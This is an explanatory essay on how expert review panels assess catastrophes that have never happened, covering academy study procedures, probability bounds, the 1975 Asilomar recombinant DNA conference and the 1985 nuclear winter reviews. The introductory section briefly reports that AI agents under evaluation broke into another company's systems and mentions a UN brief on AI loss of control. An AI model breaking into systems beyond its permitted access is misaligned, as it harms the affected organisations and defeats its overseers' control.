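# How expert review panels assess speculative claims of technological catastrophe

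## What a panel is asked to do with a catastrophe that has never happened

An expert review panel is a group of specialists whom an academy, association, government or international body appoints to assess a question and report on it. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that works under an 1863 congressional charter, often organises such panels. According to its 2016 guide, *Our Study Process*, it was producing 200 to 300 reports a year, on subjects such as vaccine safety, forensics and the Hubble Space Telescope. Most of these subjects have a record of past events. A few panels have had no such record because they assessed a speculative hazard, meaning a proposed harm that has never occurred and whose cause may not yet exist. These panels have considered whether bacteria carrying foreign DNA could start an epidemic, whether a particle collider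 could destroy the Earth, and whether people could lose control of AI systems.

Many kinds of organisation commission these reviews. The US Congress requested the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of federal nanotechnology research, and ordered the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) through a defence authorisation act. British ministers asked two academies for the 2004 nanotechnology report. The US National Science Foundation requested the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), on cell-like systems that researchers assemble from biological molecules. Physics laboratories commissioned reviews of their own colliders, and a professional association of AI researchers convened a panel in 2008. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established the Independent International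 Scientific Panel on AI.

Institutions convene panels for different reasons. A legislature or an agency has money to allocate or rules to write. A laboratory has to answer a worried public and decide whether to switch a machine on. Negotiating governments need a common account of the facts, which is why *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (United Nations University, 2025) calls expert consensus a critical component of cooperation on new technologies.

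The National Academies committee on synthetic cells observed that most US biosafety and biosecurity policy has been a reaction to crimes, laboratory accidents and outbreaks. A panel on a speculative hazard has to report before there is anything to react to. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, describes this difficulty, which is called the evidence dilemma. Governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but clear evidence may arrive only after it is too late to use it.

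### The stages of an academy study

Procedures vary between bodies. The American academies publish their procedures in detail, and federal law sets some of them, so the academies' studies are a convenient typical case.

Academy staff and the sponsor first write the statement of task, which tells the panel what to assess (British reports call it the terms of reference). A governing committee must approve it, and sometimes changes the question or turns the study down. Once the task and the budget are final, the sponsor has no control over how the study proceeds. A study of a speculative hazard could be refused for lack of evidence, since the National Academies undertake in *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* not to accept work "for which an evidence base is insufficient". A hazard with no past events can still have a good evidence base in the physics or biology on which it depends,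 but someone has to judge whether that evidence is sufficient before the study starts.

Staff then collect nominations, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list of members, which is open to public comment. Members serve unpaid and as individuals, not as delegates of an employer or a cause. The academies look for a range of disciplines and a balance of opinion. Under the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025), a person with strong views may serve as long as new information could still change those views, though the academies may then need to add someone with the opposite view.

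A strong opinion is therefore not a conflict of interest. The policy uses that term only for a financial stake that the panel's work could directly and predictably affect, or a current tie, such as employment or paid consulting, to an organisation with such a stake. Someone with a conflict may serve only if the academies can find nobody else available who has the same expertise and no conflict, and the academies must then disclose it. Members also disclose relevant relationships and publications from the previous five years. But on one committee of 14, the American watchdog group POGO (2021) counted two members with disclosed conflicts and seven more with undisclosed ties. The financial test also has a gap for speculative hazards. The people who understand a new technology best are often developing it, and research grants awarded on merit and without restrictions do not count as a conflict,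 even if the panel's advice could slow the whole field.

The committee next reads the literature, takes written submissions and hears outside speakers. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, these data-gathering meetings must, with few exceptions, be open to the public, and a federal agency may not use the advice of a committee that the government managed or controlled. The committee deliberates and drafts its report in private to keep sponsors and interest groups out of the discussion. A committee's scope and membership can change during a study. The committee on synthetic cells started in late 2024 with a broad brief on the engineering of biological systems, and its focus narrowed to synthetic cells in early 2025. Three members resigned that April, two joined in May, and one co-chair replaced another.

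Outside experts then comment anonymously on the draft. Under the current National Academies guidelines, they judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. The committee must respond to the comments but need not accept them, and one or two monitors decide whether the response is adequate. The reviewers do not endorse the conclusions or see the final text. A committee member who disagrees with the report has the right to a dissenting opinion. After the members approve the report, the academies release it to the sponsor and the public with the reviewers' names. They do not revise old reports to reflect new research, though they may start a new study.

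Reviewers also check that a report answers its whole statement of task and does not go beyond it. If the sponsor did not ask about the worst case, a committee that takes it up can expect reviewers to object. Later readers may mistake the omission for reassurance if the committee leaves it out. Committees also narrow their own tasks. The nanotechnology committee of 2006 kept to topics with at least some reliable data, and judged that assessing the more futuristic ones would be "premature and speculative at best".

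### What each kind of document commits its authors to

A consensus report represents the view of the academy that publishes it, but other documents with an academy's name on the cover may not. The whole panel adopts a consensus report's conclusions, usually after outside review, and the US academies treat the result as their own position on the statement of task.

Workshop proceedings from the National Academies record what individual speakers said, and neither the other participants nor the academies endorse those opinions. Reviewers check the text for sentences that a reader might mistake for a consensus. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund sponsored. The rules on balance and conflicts of interest apply to consensus committees but not to committees that plan workshops. Writers can easily make the mistake of presenting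 a speaker's statement in such a volume as something "the National Academies concluded."

A literature synthesis must fairly describe what existing research supports and where researchers disagree. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* had an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The report's procedures require the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and allow them to note dissenting views. The UN panel is similarly asked to document consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy, and its findings do not need UN approval. It is less clear how much of the UN panel's text each member endorses. In Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a critic objected that the panel had presented a smoothed consensus and acknowledged disagreement only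 by remarking that "no member endorses every point". The complaint seems fair, since the remark doesn't identify the disputed points.

In an internal safety study, the organisation that wants to run an experiment appoints the people who judge whether it is safe, as the collider laboratories did. The study represents the views of its authors and, once management accepts it, of the organisation. Its authors may know the machine better than anybody else, but the academies' rules on sponsors, balance and anonymous review do not bind them, so an outsider has to rely more on the argument itself.

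### Why frequency times harm does not work

Ordinary risk assessment multiplies how often something happens by how much damage it does. If 2 houses in every 1,000 burn each year and the average fire costs $100,000, the expected loss is $200 per house per year. The frequency comes from counting past fires. For an event that has never happened the count is zero, and for a technology that nobody has built there have been no trials either, so there is no frequency to calculate. Even after 1,000 trials without a catastrophe, statistics alone can exclude (at 95% confidence) only a probability above about 3 in 1,000 per trial, which is not very reassuring if the harm is human extinction.

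The 2023 nuclear risk committee divided risk into four questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and when it might happen. Likelihood can be estimated well from past frequencies where reliable data exist. The committee found little direct evidence about nuclear war, and it judged that even Hiroshima and Nagasaki offer only limited information about a conflict with modern weapons. Panels often have to rely on expert beliefs alone.

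A panel can work around the missing frequency by splitting the catastrophe into steps. If disaster requires A, then B, then C, its probability is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 study, includes this method, and Martin Hellman, in a volume edited by James Scouras, argues that it can yield a quantitative estimate for catastrophes that have not yet occurred. For nuclear war, past crises and false alarms provide some evidence for the probabilities. Where nobody has observed any of the steps, the product only combines opinions. Errors also multiply along with the probabilities. Four steps at one in ten each give one in 10,000, but if each step is really three in ten, the answer is 81 times higher.

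People disagree about whether such numbers are still worth having. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for using them when a choice cannot be avoided, because doing nothing is then one of the options, and rough expert judgements are the only basis for comparing it with the others. The nuclear committee found risk analysis useful for narrower questions and for clarifying assumptions, but thought it unclear how relevant an overall estimate was to policy.

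### Four forms of answer

Panels have responded to this problem with four forms of answer, sometimes with more than one in the same document.

An upper bound is a figure which, according to the panel's argument, the probability of a disaster does not exceed. Such figures can be extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The difficulty, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) showed in *Probing the Improbable*, is that the figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

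P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A panel's calculation supplies only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a fatal flaw, and that catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance if it did. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the panel's figure. Ord and colleagues argue that this extra uncertainty is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because practically any other value is higher than a figure so close to zero. They concede that nobody is likely to know accurately how probable a flaw is, or how probable catastrophe would be if there were one. A second, independent argument reduces the problem, because both would have to fail.

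A feasibility judgement is a conclusion about whether a dangerous technology can be built, rather than what it would do if built. If the technology is truly impossible, no further assessment is necessary. The dispute over grey goo, the scenario in which self-replicating nanoscale machines consume the living world, centred on such judgements. In practice, specialists can usually judge only the methods they know about, so their judgement may no longer hold once somebody finds another method, even though the old report remains available.

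In other cases a panel gives a range of modelled outcomes. Reviews of nuclear winter, for example, give the drop in temperature that models predict if burning cities put a given amount of soot at a given height. Each result assumes that the war happens and produces that much soot, so the middle of the range is not a forecast.

The remaining form of answer is a statement that experts disagree. This is honest when the field is divided, and useful if the panel can identify the assumption the two sides disagree about. Otherwise a minister learns little more than that the question is open.

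With any of these answers, a reader can confuse "there is no evidence that X will happen" with "there is evidence that X will not happen". If nobody has tested a well for arsenic, there is no evidence of arsenic in it. If a laboratory has tested the water by a method that would detect arsenic, and found none, there is evidence that the water is free of it. What matters is whether anyone has looked in a way that would have found the thing, and with a speculative hazard that is often impossible. The UN panel kept the two apart in a brief of September 2026, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Announcing it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel stated that it did not predict severe loss of control and did not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will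 stay controllable. (By loss of control the brief means that people cannot reliably direct, restrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own.)

### How the cases were chosen

The eight cases run from recombinant DNA in 1974 to AI loss of control in 2026, with earlier episodes where they explain a later review. In each, specialists assessed a catastrophe that had not occurred and left a document that lets readers reconstruct their reasoning. The selection favours well-documented cases and those people now cite in arguments about AI.

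These cases are not a representative sample. Cases become famous because somebody contested them or a later writer found them useful, while few people read about a panel that correctly dismissed a strange worry. Most of the documents are American or British. The sample also cannot include a panel that wrongly cleared something that then killed everyone, because nobody would be alive to record it. The cases can show how particular arguments held up or failed, but estimating how often panels are wrong would require a larger set, chosen without regard to fame.

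## Recombinant DNA: the committee of 1974 and the Asilomar conference of 1975

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces into one molecule. A bacterium that takes in such a molecule can copy it every time it divides, so a flask of bacteria can produce many copies of a frog gene, for example.

In the early 1970s the bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Biologists feared that a laboratory strain carrying a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or a gene from a tumour virus, might settle in a worker's gut and spread the gene to other bacteria and other people. This had never happened, but it could result in an untreatable infection or a rise in cancer.

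### The moratorium of 1974

The worry began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned in 1971. He wanted to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), a history by the official who later issued the US safety rules, the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg that June to object, after Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz had described the plan at a workshop. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work. Researchers had an unusual chance to look for harm from SV40 because contaminated polio vaccine had already exposed large numbers of people to it. About 100 scientists reviewed tumour viruses in January 1973 and found no sign of a change in cancer rates among several million recipients, though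 they wanted a fuller search.

By then the technique had become much easier. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had isolated an enzyme that leaves matching "sticky" ends wherever it cuts DNA, so pieces from any two sources will join. Boyer described experiments with it in June 1973 at a Gordon Research Conference, an informal scientific meeting, and the participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. In their letter, the co-chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), warned that researchers might eventually create new viruses with unpredictable effects. They asked for a committee with a very open task, "to consider this problem and to recommend specific actions or guidelines".

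At Maxine Singer's suggestion, the Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the Academy had "bounced the problem right back to the molecular biologists". Berg picked the other members, who met for one day in April 1974. The letter they published that July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), had 11 signatories. The recent experiments it described as grounds for concern were largely the signatories' own.

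In the letter, the committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 would give bacteria new plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another) carrying toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that those strains lacked, or combinations of resistance not already found in nature. Type 2 would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee also urged care with animal DNA in general, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. It acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists disliked the moratorium, but Berg and Singer (1995) recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed it.

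### The meeting

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning the research and people with special knowledge of its hazards.

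When a working group on plasmids proposed strict rules, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. Fredrickson relates that they admitted to having too little. A second, rather small group, on animal viruses, thought the existing precautions for tumour viruses would mostly be enough. One of its members, Andrew Lewis, wrote a minority report insisting that such work wait for bacteria and carrier DNA that were safer in theory. A day later the group issued an amended report, signed by eight people, that endorsed biological as well as physical barriers for this work.

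On the third evening a panel of lawyers described legal liability and the prospect of government control. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement. The organisers worked through the night on a provisional statement, and the participants argued over it until lunch on the last day. Berg then called for a show of hands, and a large majority accepted the main recommendations. Four or five people voted against, including the geneticist Joshua Lederberg; James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA; and Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator. Watson and Cohen had both signed the letter of 1974. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. The organisers revised the text after the meeting, and the Academy reviewed and approved it, but the participants never voted on the final wording.

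### Matching experiments to containment

The final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), concluded that most of the research should resume behind adequate physical and biological barriers. Physical containment means equipment and procedures that keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment means using bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory and vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry DNA into a cell) that cannot spread to other hosts. The statement set out four levels of containment, each adding precautions to the one before.

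| Level | Experiments it is meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that, on available information, should not make the host appreciably more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
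| Moderate | The experiment might produce an agent with significant potential to cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, negative air pressure, filtered vacuum lines, weakened hosts and vectors |
| High | The disease or ecological damage could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

Suppose a researcher in 1975 wanted to cut a monkey's DNA into random fragments and grow them in *E. coli*. The statement treated DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, as more suspect than DNA from other sources because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The experiment therefore required a moderate-risk laboratory and a host and vector shown to grow poorly outside it. Once the researcher had fully characterised a fragment and found it harmless, it could go into ordinary vectors at the moderate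 level, or into safer ones at the low level when these became available. Frog DNA would have needed only low-risk containment from the start, with the safest host and vector available, unless the frog made a dangerous product. The statement deferred work with toxin genes, DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products.

This procedure used no probabilities. Estimating the risk of the monkey experiment would have required the chance that a fragment contained a virus, that the bacterium escaped and survived, that the viral DNA entered human cells, and that the infection spread. Berg and colleagues conceded that they knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, even less about whether added DNA would help or hinder them, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms. Containment doesn't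 require all of this knowledge, because a host that dies outside the laboratory lowers the total risk whatever the other factors are. The statement did say that special hosts and vectors could improve safety "by many orders of magnitude", but that is a ratio between two risks that nobody knew.

The ranking still depended on informal guesses about likelihood, which the statement called "intuitive at first". One guess was that combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in the wild needed only minimal containment. This is a natural-precedent argument, in which a process is inferred to be safe because it has happened many times in nature without disaster.

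### What was left out

Participants at the conference considered accidents but set aside deliberate misuse. Many thought the new Biological Weapons Convention had dealt with germ warfare. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

One of the five subject areas on the programme covered "ethical and legal concerns", but the lawyers spoke mostly about regulation, liability and the public's right to a say. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who took part, complained that same year that the meeting had not explicitly considered wider social and ethical implications, including the eventual engineering of humans (Inf'OGM, 2025). Berg and Singer answered that the omission was deliberate, because time was short and such applications were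 speculative and not imminent. This argument is a little awkward, since the hazards that the conference did assess were speculative too. The difference was that laboratories were ready to start the experiments that raised those hazards.

Another gap was the handling of financial interests. Cohen and Boyer had applied for a patent on the technique in 1974, and both attended the conference. According to Cobb, Berg was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks beforehand, and if it had become known, the scientists' self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich. The academies' current rules are meant to ensure that such interests are disclosed.

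No members of the general public attended. Science for the People, an activist group, sent an open letter demanding public participation and a longer moratorium. Its signatories included working molecular biologists, but the conference did not formally discuss it. The French participant Philippe Kourilsky regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view". Cobb adds that China and the Global South had no representatives and that few women attended. The participant list that Fredrickson prints does not include Pollack or Mertz, whose doubts had started the affair.

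### How the fears were tested

The NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. After about a year and a half of committee work, NIH (1976) announced its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They applied only to laboratories that NIH ran or funded, and they prohibited the deliberate release of engineered organisms. NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* notes that they were also stricter than the Asilomar scheme. Disputes over the research broke out in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Ann Arbor, Michigan. Members of Congress drafted bills to control the research, but none became law.

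The first serious reassessment consisted mostly of reasoning about the strain laboratories used, *E. coli* K-12, which descends from a sample taken from a patient in the 1920s. To start an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to survive the stomach, establish itself in the intestine, cause illness and reach new hosts, and K-12 is poor at several of these. Specialists in infectious disease who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that a piece of foreign DNA would not turn it into an epidemic pathogen. Some of the evidence had been available at Asilomar, where Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid group's report also contained calculations on the question. Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for the participants to reflect on them.

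A team at NIH that included Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested the remaining fear, about tumour viruses, using polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents. They inserted the virus's whole genome into a plasmid, put the plasmid into weakened K-12 bacteria, and fed the bacteria to mice or injected them. The team reported in 1979 that the mice showed no sign of infection. They did infect mice by injecting a bacterial virus that carried two copies of the polyoma genome joined end to end, from which a cell can recover one complete copy, but this carrier virus was much less infectious than ordinary polyoma.

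The experiment was a good test because it used conditions that favoured the feared accident, with a complete and highly infectious virus and a sensitive animal. It could not cover every gene or every host. The result with the double genome also showed that cloned viral DNA was not always inert, although a laboratory worker would be unlikely to encounter it by injection. When the NIH committee voted in September 1979 to exempt much of the work with K-12, one objector wrote to Fredrickson that several questions raised at Falmouth remained open and that the results were far from clear-cut.

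NIH first substantially relaxed its guidelines in December 1978 and revised them frequently afterward. By 1995, Berg and Singer reported, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, put the number of experiments in the hundreds of millions, with no documented hazard to public health. If there had been 100 million similar experiments and no disaster, that record alone would put the chance of disaster below about 3 in 100 million per experiment, at 95% confidence. This is strong evidence about the risk of routine cloning, but much weaker evidence about the deferred experiments with toxins and dangerous pathogens, which were not similar.

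### Responsible, needless or self-serving

*A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, distinguishes three ways people remember Asilomar. Some see it as a model of ethical self-government, some as a needless disruption of research, and some as an elitist attempt to avoid outside control.

Berg defends the first view. In his opinion, the scientists won the public's trust by raising the alarm against their own interests and letting reporters watch the argument. Berg and Singer also praise the rules for starting strict and loosening as knowledge grew, unlike environmental regulations that arrive only after an injury or stay in place after the risk has proved small. The record supports them on the rules, but the claim about trust is harder to accept without qualification, given the angry public dispute that followed the conference.

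Watson came to hold the second view, and called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", a remark quoted in Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute. Berg and Singer grant that those who saw no risk turned out to be right. Fredrickson replies that the decision should not be judged by a safety record that did not yet exist, which seems correct. A better complaint is that the panel had too few experts on epidemics. With more of them, it might have reached the Falmouth conclusion about K-12 two years earlier. The pause lasted only about seven months, but the restrictions that followed lasted much longer and required new laboratories.

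Direct testimony supports the third view. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the meeting, recalls in Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the legal experts warned the scientists that less informed people would step in if they failed to act. Berg also writes that participants had a stake in not leaving the rules to others. But a wish to keep control doesn't show that the rules were lax, and NIH soon tightened them. The more lasting objection is about who gets to define the problem. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy is scientific self-regulation more than any specific rule, and that this approach protected scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually led to "reactive distrust".

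Asilomar nevertheless became a standard precedent. A panel of AI researchers met at the same site in 2009, and people still propose the conference as a model for AI.

### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar to discuss biotechnology again. They included social scientists, artists, Indigenous representatives and about 60 early-career participants. Their subjects ranged from biological weapons to mirror life, a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Some researchers had already called for a moratorium on mirror life. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told Central Florida Public Media that it had been appropriate to leave the 1975 question to experts because so few people could do the work, but that researchers alone should not decide such matters now.

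Participants wrote 27 "entreaties" rather than a single statement, and each needed the support of only about a tenth of those attending. Cobb, who was there, saw the entreaties as a starting point for discussion, and noted that the meeting had barely touched on human genetic engineering, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, or gene drives, which can spread a modification through a wild population. Outside critics had other complaints. GMWatch, a group critical of genetic engineering, quoted Tina Stevens and Stuart Newman of the Alliance for Humane Biotechnology, who traced the precedent of scientists overseeing themselves to the 1975 conference.

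Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the change of format matters. In 1975 the scientists committed themselves to restrictions, which NIH could turn into binding rules. Those who signed the 2025 entreaties were asking others to act and committed themselves to nothing. The 1975 meeting also had an easier task, because it dealt with one question and a few laboratories, and a funding agency could enforce the answer. In 2025 the technology was cheap and widespread, and its users were too numerous to gather in one room.

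## Nuclear winter: the US academies' reviews of 1985 and 2025

Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that smoke from a nuclear war might cause. Researchers tested one of the main fears about recombinant DNA by feeding altered bacteria to mice, but a direct test of nuclear winter would require burning many cities, so scientists have had to rely mostly on models. The US academies reviewed the subject in 1985 and again in 2025.

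### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion starts fires in two ways. Its flash ignites combustible material, and its blast wave wrecks buildings and vehicles, some of which then catch fire. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), these fires can merge into one very large fire with a strong updraught if fuel is plentiful, ignition is widespread and the weather is favourable.

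The smoke's effect on climate depends greatly on how high the updraught carries it. The National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985) put the world's ordinary smoke emissions at about 200 teragrams a year (a teragram is a million tonnes), slightly more than its main estimate for an entire nuclear war. Ordinary smoke doesn't cause a winter because it comes from scattered fires throughout the year, contains little soot, stays mostly within a kilometre of the ground and disappears within about ten days, mainly in rain. Smoke from burning cities would contain more soot and rise several kilometres. There the soot would absorb sunlight and heat the surrounding air, which could lift the smoke further, above most of the rain.

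The ground below would cool because soot blocks sunlight much more effectively than it traps heat. Ordinary clouds also block sunlight, but they offset much of the loss by sending infrared heat back down. Crops would have too little light and warmth, and a short cold spell in the growing season can destroy a harvest. People in countries that no bomb had hit could go hungry as their own crops failed and food imports stopped.

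A 1975 National Research Council report on the long-term effects of nuclear war missed the importance of fires and smoke. Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in 1982. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear winter*, usually called TTAPS after their initials. They used models developed for volcanic eruptions to simulate wars of several thousand megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT). In many of the simulated wars, average light levels could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. The paper started a fierce debate among scientists and policymakers, which lasted for the rest of the decade, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024).

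### The committee of 1985

The US Department of Defense had asked the National Research Council for a review in early 1983, before TTAPS appeared. George Carrier of Harvard chaired the committee of 18. Its task was to determine how a major nuclear war would change the atmosphere, quantifying the changes as far as current knowledge allowed, and to recommend research. This excluded radioactive fallout and the effects on living things and society. Frank Press, the Council's chairman, called the consequences for life on Earth "the next logical step" and wrote that someone should and would address them.

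Three of the committee's members, Birks, Toon and Turco, had helped to create the hypothesis under review, and some of the committee's temperature results came from the TTAPS model. Its agreement with TTAPS was therefore not independent confirmation. Other members included two retired vice admirals and a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and this mixture gave the committee expertise and some balance.

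In *The Baseline Nuclear Exchange*, a chapter of the report, the committee assumed a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in which the two sides detonated 25,000 weapons, about half of the American and Soviet stockpiles, with a total yield of 6,500 megatons. About 1,500 megatons of this fell on the 1,000 largest urban areas because they contained military and economic targets. The committee described this as neither the most likely war nor the worst case. It did not estimate how likely a war was or describe how one might begin.

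To estimate the smoke, the committee multiplied five factors:

smoke = yield that starts fires × area ignited per megaton × fuel per unit of area × fraction of fuel burned × smoke per unit of fuel burned

The first two factors give the area burned. The committee then varied some of the values within limits it considered plausible.

| Urban fires | Low | Baseline | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned | 125,000 km² | 250,000 km² | 375,000 km² |
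| Fuel per square metre | 20 kg | 40 kg | 40 kg |
| Fraction of fuel burned | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Smoke per kilogram burned, after early removal by rain | 10 g | 20 g | 40 g |
| Total smoke | about 20 Tg | about 150 Tg | about 450 Tg |

Forest fires raised the baseline by 30 teragrams, to 180. They added nothing to the low end of the range, which stayed at 20, and 200 to the high end, which rose to 650. The National Research Council committee warned that this was "not an uncertainty range". The range showed how the answer changed with the inputs, and the committee gave no probability that the true value lay inside it.

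There was little evidence for some of these inputs. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were the only cities that nuclear weapons had set on fire. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful, but it burned about 7 square kilometres, compared with 13 at Hiroshima, because hills shielded parts of Nagasaki. The committee also assumed that rain forming in the fire plumes would remove half of the urban smoke, although it knew of only a few well-documented cases of such rain.

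How much the smoke darkens the ground depends on its optical depth, τ. A fraction e^(−τ) of the sunlight falling straight down on a smoke layer passes through without being scattered or absorbed. If 180 teragrams spread evenly over the northern hemisphere, each square metre would have about 0.7 grams above it. That gives an optical depth of about 4, which lets through about 2% of the direct light, plus some scattered light. Once the optical depth exceeds about 2, adding smoke makes little difference because the smoke already blocks most of the sunlight. *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, the report's climate chapter, put the edge of this saturated region at roughly 40 to 50 teragrams for smoke spread over the northern middle latitudes. Below that, the cooling would shrink rapidly as the amount of smoke decreased. The baseline was well above this threshold, but the low end of the range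 was below it.

The TTAPS model represented a single column of air. It left out the warmth that oceans supply to nearby land and the gaps between patches of smoke, so its results did not represent typical temperature changes across a continent. Three-dimensional models included the oceans and the winds, though none could yet fully simulate how heated smoke changes the winds that carry it. They indicated that a summer war could cool the continents of the northern temperate zone by 10 to 25°C, and the coasts by much less. A winter war might change temperatures in that zone very little.

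The committee concluded that there was "a clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the land in the northern temperate zone, unless one or more factors lay near the mild end of their ranges or it had overlooked some mitigating effect. It declined to endorse any specific figure with confidence. Some reviewers of the draft had wanted the committee to conclude only that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee replied that the stakes might be too high to wait for a strong scientific case, and that people would misread a report without conclusions as a refutation of nuclear winter. It also argued that working through the numbers helped identify which factors mattered most. These are good reasons, as long as readers notice the qualifications.

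The committee judged that what was known about prehistoric eruptions and asteroid impacts neither supported nor refuted its conclusions. These events had released as much energy as a nuclear war and perhaps as much dust, but they had not produced the same highly absorbing soot.

J. B. Knox, a scientist at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, sent the committee's summary to colleagues in December 1984. In his covering memo, *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study* (Knox, 1984), he expressed relief that the report was as good as it was, but thought the committee had played down the uncertainty about emissions from urban and forest fires. He suspected that this uncertainty might be larger than the uncertainty about how smoke particles clump together and wash out soon after a fire.

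Accepting that nuclear winter was possible did not commit anyone to a particular policy. In a 1985 report that Congress required, the Department of Defense discussed what the climatic effects meant for deterrence, arms reductions, missile defence and civil defence, and argued that these effects supported its existing policies.

### SCOPE and the "nuclear autumn"

The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of a federation of national academies and other scientific bodies, also published an international study in 1985, which assessed a war of about 6,000 megatons. *Executive Summary of Volume I*, by Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, summarised the physical effects. Their group included Turco and Crutzen, so it was not fully independent of the earlier work either. They also found that a severe disturbance of the climate was possible.

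SCOPE's second volume covered agriculture, which the American committee had been told to leave out. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the researchers had studied individual crops, how much regional populations depended on them, and what would happen if the food trade broke down. They found that some crops could fail altogether. A temperature drop that looks moderate in a climate model can therefore cause famine, a risk that readers of the American report alone could easily have missed.

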